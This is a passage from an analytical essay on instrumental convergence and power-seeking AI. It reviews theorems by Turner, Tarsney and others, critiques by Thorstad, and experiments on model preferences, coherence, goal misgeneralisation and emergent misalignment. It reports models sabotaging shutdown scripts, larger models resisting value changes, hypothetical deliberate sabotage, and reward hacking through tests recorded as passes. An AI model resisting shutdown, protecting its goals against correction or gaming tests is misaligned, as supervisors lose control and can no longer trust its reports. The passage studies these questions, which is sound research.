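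The reasons also depend on the agent's situation. An agent with reliable advisers may gain little from becoming more intelligent itself. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain. An agent whose rivals have already taken everything may have nowhere to expand. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes this dependence explicit with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which certain means become necessary given a certain end, pursued over a long period in a certain environment. He treats the end as something that makers impose on an AI system, as a carpenter imposes a purpose on a bed, but the developers of a neural network, unlike the carpenter, may not know what end they have imposed.

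Bostrom says that convergence lets us predict an agent's instrumental aims but not its specific actions. A superintelligence might pursue a predictable aim by a plan that nobody would think of, perhaps one that uses undiscovered physics. A supervisor might correctly expect an agent to want more computing power without knowing whether it will ask for it, buy it or steal it. Convergence also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people while cooperating helps it calculate more digits, and stop when it doesn't.

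### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* extends the example of the chess program whose win is foreseeable but whose moves are not. In it, former world champion Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell from their moves who is better, and in any given position he would guess the same next move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is the stronger player therefore doesn't help him predict any move, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will win.

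This prediction relies on knowing what Kasparov wants. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* contrasted him with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the odds of each bounce can predict that the ball will reach the bottom without assuming it is trying to get there. But to predict the result of the chess game, the reader argued, one has to know that Kasparov is trying to win. If he were letting a child beat him, his skill would make a loss more certain.

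Orthogonality means that an observer can't infer an AI's goals from its intelligence. Instrumental convergence can partly substitute for knowing those goals, much as someone watching an unfamiliar board game might guess that a player will want to keep the most powerful pieces. That guess is good for most board games, but it fails in the chess variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces.

### Two doors

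A small example shows how far such guesses can go. A machine has to choose between two doors. Door A leads to one end state, and door B leads to a hall from which the machine can reach any one of three others. Nobody knows what it wants, so suppose that it ranks the four end states at random, with all 24 rankings equally likely, and takes whichever door leads to its favourite. The favourite is behind door B in 18 of the 24 rankings, so

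P(B) = 18/24 = 3/4.

Each of the four end states is the machine's favourite with probability 1/4, and three of them are behind door B. An observer who doesn't know the machine's goal can therefore bet on door B and be right three times out of four, but any guess about the exact end state will be right only one time in four.

Now suppose that developers trained the machine so that A's end state is its favourite with probability 0.7. The machine will then take door A with probability 0.7 and door B with probability 0.3. This reverses the earlier prediction, even though door B still leads to three times as many end states. The machine is more likely to take door B only if the probability that its favourite is behind door A is below one half. If door A represents accepting shutdown, developers who want a corrigible machine are trying to make that probability as high as they can.

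### Turner and colleagues' theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results of this kind. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, each with a reward, and its action determines the next state or the probabilities of possible next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

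They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the machine can no longer influence. E is an average over the reward functions the machine might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards of the four end states are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the machine stays forever in the end state it reaches. Its power just behind door A is then 1/2, the average of one random number. In the hall behind door B it is 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

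For their main results, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, instead of assuming that rewards are random in this way. An action "tends" to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative is.

The proof pairs each of the 6 rankings that favour door A with one that favours door B. Whenever A's end state ranks first, swapping its reward with that of one fixed end state behind B makes B the better choice. The other 12 rankings put one of B's two remaining end states first, so they favour B as well. The same argument works in much larger environments, provided that the possible futures after one action contain a relabelled copy of the possible futures after the other.

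Shutdown fits this pattern because designers often model it as a single state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes reachable. If the agent's only objective is its long-run average reward, most ways of assigning rewards to the states make it optimal not to die immediately. This result doesn't depend on the game's usual scoring.

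The same mathematics applies to any single state in which a robot could remain forever. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to stay permanently on one particular spot in the middle of a room, because there are other spots where it could stay. It may still pass through that spot, since it can leave again, but it tends to avoid shutdown altogether because it can't leave that state. The theorem doesn't assume a fear of death or a desire to dominate, which answers critics who think that worries about power-seeking AI come only from imagining machines as people.

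The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

A more serious limit is that "most" counts every reassignment of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem establishes how many goals favour an action, but not how probable those goals are, which training determines. The 3/4 and the 0.7 in the example of the doors illustrate this difference.

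### Tarsney's limits on ranking power

Turner and colleagues' results may depend largely on their assumptions that the agent adds up rewards step by step and that the environment has convenient symmetries. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes neither assumption. His agents face a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each agent assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility, the average weighted by probability.

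Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals by randomly drawing the utilities it assigns to outcomes. He assumes that any reshuffling of these utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no range of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

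Sometimes one position gives an agent every option that another does, and more. An expected-utility maximiser never does worse by choosing the larger set of options, and one with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, an agent with random goals is almost certain to choose it and may accept some risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power are rough examples of things that expand an agent's options, because they can help with almost any goal.

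Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. It can also ignore information it has no use for, so learning something never leaves it with fewer options if it gives up nothing to do so.

He admits that real choices rarely meet these conditions, since each option usually rules out something that another would have allowed. Even door B doesn't meet them, because choosing it rules out door A's end state. Door B's end states include a relabelled copy of that end state, but in general this guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. In one of Tarsney's examples, a random agent chooses the position with more options exactly half the time.

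He also proves that no definition of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will tend to do. With four outcomes, his proof comes down to a choice between two offers:

- The agent may rule out one outcome of its choice, and each of the other three then has probability 1/3.
- The agent may raise one outcome of its choice to probability 1/2, and each of the other three then has probability 1/6.

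Suppose an agent can either rule out one outcome or raise the probability of one. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome utility 0 and the others utility 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, and at most 5/6 if it takes the other offer. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome utility 1 and the others utility 0. Its expected utility is at most 1/3 if it rules out an outcome, but 1/2 if it raises the probability of its favourite. Neither offer gives more power to both agents, so predicting the choice requires some knowledge of which kind of agent is more likely.

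Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents pursue power by default has some truth, but may have limited predictive use without substantive information about their final goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have no reason to prefer another position, however easy or hard its goals were to satisfy. Most agents would be tempted by power close to this, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt would greatly set back their goals.

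If AI agents operate among many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out being left alone, instrumental convergence may predict little about them. Their behaviour would depend on both their goals and how much control they could realistically gain. For example, an office assistant that can only change a calendar is far from absolute power, whatever its goals.

Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is what worries people about misaligned AI. Tarsney doesn't model that conflict, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

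### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that arguments for catastrophic risk need far more than convergence provides. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably pursue those things.
- They will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

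An agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help with many of its goals. Thorstad says money would help with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even people who do rob banks seldom try to rule the world. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds a related gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises a charity's chance of building a hospital, but that gives the charity very little reason to buy one.

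Thorstad is right that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. But his comparison with bank robbery doesn't show that AI agents will hold back. His other values keep him from robbing banks, and the orthogonality thesis is a reason not to assume that an AI shares them. In Turner and colleagues' model, the reward function already includes everything the agent cares about, so an agent with scruples would have rewards that reflected them. The disagreement is about how likely training is to produce such an agent.

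He thinks the likelihood is fairly high for systems that learn from vast amounts of human text. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, its answer ruled out giving everyone tumours for research. This is some evidence that the model would not interpret the instruction in a disastrously literal way, but it is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do, because a system can give the right moral answer without acting on it.

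Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues have changed the premise, because their theorem is about avoiding shutdown rather than disempowering humanity. An agent could keep itself running in order to save the whales or drink green tea. The theorem would explain why an agent already intent on disempowering humanity would be hard to stop, but not why an agent would want to disempower humanity.

This objection succeeds against the argument about human extinction or disempowerment, but it matters less for supervision. An agent that resists being stopped is a problem for its supervisor even if its only goal is to save whales. The off-switch game is a separate model of whether an agent that is uncertain about what people want would let them switch it off.

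Thorstad also proposes what he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing except count sheep. It can move freely within this Dreamland but never leave. If they put a hundred such states behind door A, random ranking gives

P(A) = 100/103,

or about 97%. Either most agents would now walk into Dreamland, in which case the danger has a cheap solution, or they would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them accordingly. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If a hundred states can amount to one, the number of states behind a door says little about where an agent will go.

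Defenders of convergence could reply that agents doing useful work will mostly have goals about the outside world. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has no use for Dreamland, however many rooms Dreamland has. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what agents want, not on counting.

Dreamland poses less of a problem for Tarsney's argument about survival. An agent that stays outside can still enter later, so apart from the delay, waiting leaves it with at least as many options. This reasoning holds however finely anyone divides Dreamland into states, but it assumes that waiting carries no penalty, and designers could impose one.

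Thorstad's most important objection is that reassigned values don't motivate anyone. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to reassign those values, and in 18 of them his favourite option is a crime. These are the same numbers as for the two doors, yet nobody would conclude that he is 75% likely to become a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him more dangerous. His character comes from his upbringing and capacity to learn, which don't produce values at random.

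This objection seems decisive against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. It is compatible with the theorem itself, since Turner and colleagues had already noted that some reassignments are more likely than others. Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is itself a forecast, and his formal objections don't support it, because they leave open whether the probability at door A is 0.99 or 0.01.

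Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that policymakers' unprecedented concern about existential risk requires a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney thinks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. These views are compatible, because a probability may be high enough to take seriously even if it has not been firmly established.

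### The timing problem

Of the convergent aims, keeping one's final goals matters most for teaching AI systems, because an agent that protects its goals has a reason to resist retraining. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal to make its promises credible, or drop part of a complicated goal because storing it would take more resources than it is likely to be worth. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) makes the more general claim that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

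The argument distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Claims about convergence concern means-rationality, which an agent violates only by failing to take a required means to a goal it has. Suppose a machine wants paperclips on Monday and does everything that goal requires, then gives up the goal on Tuesday and makes none. It is means-rational on both days because it never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time.

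This works well if the goal lapses overnight, but it is less convincing if the machine decides on Monday to delete the goal. Häggström's paperclip maximiser judged any change of goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. A machine that on Monday wants paperclips to exist on Tuesday can do the same, and deleting the goal would then be a poor way to get those paperclips.

The answer therefore depends on how the agent values the future. One objection to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that AI systems may well judge all future states by their present values, which amounts to maximising

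E[Σ_t V_now(s_t)],

where s_t is the state of the world at time t. Such an agent has a reason to keep V_now in place, so that its later actions continue to serve it. Now replace V_now with V_t, whatever the agent happens to value at time t. That agent has no such reason, and might do best by acquiring a goal that is easy to satisfy. An agent that cares only about the next moment has no reason to protect its later goals either.

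Another critic of *A Timing Problem* thinks the whole dispute is about words. The critic argues that people should fear an agent that cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whether or not we call that a goal. This seems too dismissive, because the paper does show that goal preservation doesn't follow from means-rationality alone. But an agent could preserve its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to. Tarsney's theorems don't settle the matter, since he assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change. Only evidence about trained systems can show how strongly they protect their goals.

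### What computability theory proves

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes a different kind of argument, which appears to show that prediction is impossible even when people know the goal. The argument is based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

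Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether there could be a general test for harm. Call it Harm(R, D), a procedure that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D. Their proof that no such test exists has four steps:

1. Take any program T and input I, where T runs in isolation and can't harm anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
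3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T stops.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a test that judges every program correctly. Many programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that prints the word "hello" and stops is harmless, and one that runs the harmful step immediately is harmful. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes that the proof covers "only … arbitrary programs".

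Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would not be an ordinary program. They assume that it could simulate any other program and that its input would be the state of the world. If so, no test could give the right answer about that system for every possible input. But an ordinary computer with unlimited memory could also simulate any program, and people routinely predict what a computer will do with a particular spreadsheet. A test that fails on some possible inputs could still cover the ones a system will actually receive, or predict its behaviour on them with high probability.

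Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparison with "busy beavers" illustrates. Busy beavers are very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping, and no general method can identify them all. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for machines with five working states was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines of that size remained unresolved. Mathematicians have since settled every five-state case, although the general problem remains undecidable.

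The theorem also assumes a demanding standard of control. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if the controller blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to run otherwise. A more cautious controller could run only programs it can prove safe and block the rest, including some harmless ones. Engineers already do something similar when they use formal verification to prove that restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, have certain properties. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence restricted in this way could still help with epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but this doubt about usefulness doesn't follow from the theorem.

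They also observe that people run billions of programs without any proof that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and feel safe for all practical purposes. They say it is not obvious whether anyone could be similarly confident about a superintelligence. Computability theory can't answer that question, because the proof is the same for a system with benevolent goals as for a paperclip maximiser.

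## Experiments on the goals of trained models

Researchers run experiments to find out which goals training produces. Some test whether a model's choices are consistent enough to count as pursuing a goal, and whether more capable models choose more consistently. Others train a model towards a known target and then observe what it does in new situations.

### Reading goals from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the outcomes in case the model favoured one of the letters.

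They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability that the language model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the prediction is Φ(1), or about 84%. The researchers chose the means and variances that best matched the answers. When even the best numbers match badly, the choices don't add up to a ranking.

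Larger models made choices that better matched a single ranking. Choices don't fit a ranking if they form a cycle, as when a model prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to ten dollars, and ten dollars to the kayak. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns of choices are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets.

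Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore loosely predict what a model will answer even when it isn't restricted to choosing between two letters.

OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues inferred the exchange rates between countries by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country and finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 1, a utility gap of 2.3 gives a rate of ten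 to one, and a gap of 4.6 gives a hundred to one. Small errors in the fitted utilities can therefore change the rate a great deal, which makes it less reliable than the ranking behind it.

To measure corrigibility, the researchers took pairs of outcomes and described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed. They counted a reversal as more severe when the model's utilities for the two outcomes were further apart. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of a reversal and the utility the model assigns to it, so a low score means that the model assigns especially low utility to losing its strongest preferences. Larger models had lower scores. This is what Bostrom would expect if agents have reason to keep their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. Not every instrumental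 aim grew stronger with scale. Larger models became averse to gaining power by coercion, and their moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change.

### Why capable models agree

The models' utilities also became more alike as their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went up. Mazeika and colleagues guess that the cause is pre-training on overlapping data. This fits Heylighen's view that language models absorb values as well as knowledge from the people who wrote their training text. But if the guess is right, capability itself does not produce the shared preferences, and two equally capable models trained on very different texts might have different preferences. The experiment can't show whether capability or overlapping data is the cause, because the more capable models had also learned more from much the same sources.

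Measurement noise may exaggerate the trend. If two small models have identical preferences, but half of the variance in each one's measured utilities is noise, those utilities will correlate at only 0.5. Larger models answer more consistently, so their measured utilities would correlate more strongly even if size had no effect on what models prefer. The same noise would pull a small model's corrigibility score towards zero, whatever its attitude to change. It is hard to say how much of either trend noise accounts for.

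### Indifference, ambiguity and new cases

A forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it has no firm preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that in such cases GPT-4o tended to pick "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". To keep these habits from looking like preferences, they averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options, which turns either habit into an even split.

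However, swapping the letters can't remove every accidental influence. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model with no preference between countries may choose based on weak associations with their names, which remain when the order changes. They report that when Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This casts doubt on the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it doesn't prove that the model is indifferent, since developers may have trained it to sound impartial whenever it can.

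Ambiguous instructions can also make a model seem to have a goal. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) told models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. An agent determined to survive would presumably have kept resisting despite the clearer prompt.

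Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. Someone who prefers a bicycle to a kayak shouldn't switch to the kayak because the bicycle now has better brakes. They turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into "ladders" of seven versions, ordered from least to most attractive, and discarded those whose order was open to doubt, which left 100. They compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and counted how often the model's preference for the ladder outcome stayed the same or rose at each step up the ladder.

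| Model | Consistent ladders, without reasoning | Consistent ladders, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 moves a rate by five percentage points, which can be enough to fail the whole comparison. But seven different numbers in random order would be in ascending order only once in 5,040 times, so even the smallest model was far from choosing at random. The models seem to have preferences that usually respond to reasons, but with more lapses than we would expect from the low rate of cycles.

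*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicated the original finding with seven newer models and choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. But the study also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable across seven languages, with typing errors, and when the question followed long stretches of code from a software-repair task. By contrast, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences among countries shift with the context in which people deploy it. This may be because a new deployment gives the model a different role, which a typing error doesn't do. The shift matters more to a supervisor than the stability, because she needs to predict how the model will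 behave in the job it actually has.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study a model's mistakes instead of its preferences. A model might fail by consistently doing the same wrong thing, as a paperclip maximiser would, or by doing something different every time. They separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

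For a system that outputs numbers, the error is the average squared distance from the target. The bias is the distance from the system's average output to the target, and the variance is the average squared distance of its outputs from their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. Three systems with a target of 0 show how it works:

| Outputs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
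|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, at random | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 or 2, at random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

A system that always outputs 2 and one that alternates between 2 and −2 are equally far from the target of 0, but only the first seems to be aiming at something else. A system that outputs either 0 or 2 is right half the time, and its mistakes are always too high.

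Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to Claude Sonnet 4, to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and to Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI risk, and repairs to real software. They collected at least 30 answers to each question for most tasks. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and compared the result with a perfect score.

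The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. To check whether this was because harder questions take longer, the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it made errors more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

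*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that would apply to any reasoner, human or machine. A long argument may make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can, in which case answers that follow long reasoning would vary more. A supervisor could still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign, but the correlation between length and variation would be only weak evidence of whether the model has a stable goal.

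Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call the rise noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

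Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance, the inconsistent part of the error, by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the system that outputs 0 or 2, averaging four attempts cuts the variance from 1 to 0.25 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Experiments with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini confirmed the effect. A supervisor can use this method for questions that an agent can answer several times, but can't average actions such as deleting a database. Repetition also won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time.

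### What error-incoherence leaves out

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful reward misspecification, so the training objective rewarded what the designers wanted. This is the most important limit on their results, because it means that the experiments provide little evidence about the chatbot whose raters reward flattery. The researchers divide bias into a part that comes from the model missing its training objective and a part that comes from the objective missing the designers' intention. As models become more capable, the first part and the variance may both shrink towards zero. The second part would remain, and the researchers worry that it would then dominate. For example, if designers want 0 but reward 2, a perfectly trained system outputs 2 every time and has an error-incoherence of 0.

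They also need a known right answer for each task, so they can't measure bias on open-ended goals or hidden ones.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A rock is perfectly coherent by this definition, while a model that rarely errs can still score near 1. This is more worrying when the rare error is deliberate. Suppose a system outputs 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1 in the other, where 1 stands for sabotage. Its bias² is 0.0001 and its variance is 0.0099, so its error-incoherence is 0.99. An agent that sabotaged its users' work one time in a hundred would therefore be rated almost entirely incoherent, even if it did so carefully and for a reason.

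RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved as models got larger. For Gemma 3, another family of open models, consistency improved on four of the five groups of questions. He adds that the small networks that failed to imitate the optimiser lacked the ability to do so, rather than having a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues replied that they agreed with some of this. They said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Their summary now describes the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", and they call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. That seems a fair reading of the data.

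Graham and colleagues go further and say that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with size on Hägele and colleagues' own raw data. Their experiment comes closest to a repeat on newer models, though it measures contradictions and not errors. They wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clear answers, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference would easily explain a change of mind. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread of the answers by their entropy,

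H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in position k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues don't claim to have proved that these models are coherent, since they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

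### How preferences can be stable while errors vary

Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's choices between outcomes fit a single ranking. Their method can't find errors, because a question such as whether a kayak is better than a horse has no right answer. Hägele and colleagues use questions that do have a right answer and study how the model gets them wrong. A model can have stable preferences and high error-incoherence, like a student who wants full marks in every examination but makes different mistakes each time.

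The two groups also treat variation between attempts differently. If a model prefers one outcome in 12 of 20 answers, Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure checks only whether the ranking predicts the more frequent choice, so the other eight answers don't lower the score. Hägele and colleagues measure such disagreement between answers as variance.

So both groups can be right, and neither result shows how definite the goals of a capable agent will be. A model's stated preferences may not guide a long series of actions, and its mistakes on exam questions may not resemble those of an agent with a badly chosen objective. On current evidence, models acquire fairly stable preferences about many things. The evidence that these preferences keep getting more coherent as models grow is weaker than it looked in 2025, mainly because of Ajayi and colleagues' results.

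### Training with the right reward

Even if a model has a definite goal, it may not be the one its designers trained it for. An early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

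The reward in this experiment was correct, since the agent got it only for the coin. But in every training level

reward for reaching the coin = reward for reaching the right-hand end,

so nothing in the score favoured one goal over the other. Goal misgeneralisation is the name for this kind of failure, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation and the intended goal doesn't. CoinRun is a real case of the gap between reward and goal that limits Dung's argument from reward functions.

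Putting the coin in different places during training made the agent more likely to go for the coin. This remedy requires designers to notice that two goals coincide in their data. That is easy enough with a coin and a wall, but a language model's training data may contain a great many such coincidences, and nobody has a list of them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a language model on requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code. The broad misalignment did not appear in a comparison experiment where the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The answers were almost the same in both experiments, so the difference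 apparently came from what they implied about whoever was giving them.

Researchers have produced similar effects with other data. One set of training examples contains answers that exploit a stated measure of success without completing the task. Betley and colleagues made another set from innocent personal facts that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Some researchers attribute the results to the model adopting a different persona, a character it learned from human text.

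Graham and colleagues doubt that these models have a single persona. They applied their test for contradictions to versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned in this way. When they asked the original model to describe itself, it took the same position all 20 times. The version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The version trained on Hitler's biography often said it was the chancellor of Germany, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?", a confusion that a coherent imitation of Hitler would not show.

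Across all the fine-tuned models, entropy was 0.10 to 0.85 higher, which multiplies the effective number of positions by between 1.1 and 2.3. Graham and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Adding written-out reasoning to the training answers lowered entropy by 0.16 to 0.33, but the models remained less consistent than ordinary ones.
- Changing the tone of the answers made no noticeable difference.
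- Mixing harmless examples into the data brought consistency back to normal. They tried this only on models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, and in a small number of trials.

These remedies address contradiction, which is separate from misalignment. Two of the most incoherent models had also become less capable. On a test of school mathematics, the model trained on insecure code scored 16 points lower than before, and the model trained to exploit measures of success scored 20 points lower. Some of their contradictions may come from this general loss of ability.

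Researchers usually report how often such a model gives a misaligned answer. That rate isn't enough to tell whether the model has a stable bad goal or drifts between characters, some of them bad. Both are dangerous for someone relying on the model's advice. But the experiments are better evidence that a small amount of training can spoil behaviour in unexpected places than that it can give a model a new goal it will pursue consistently.

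### Reward hacking that spreads

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples on purpose, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training, when a system gets the reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a coding agent might make a program stop early in a way that the test software records as a pass.

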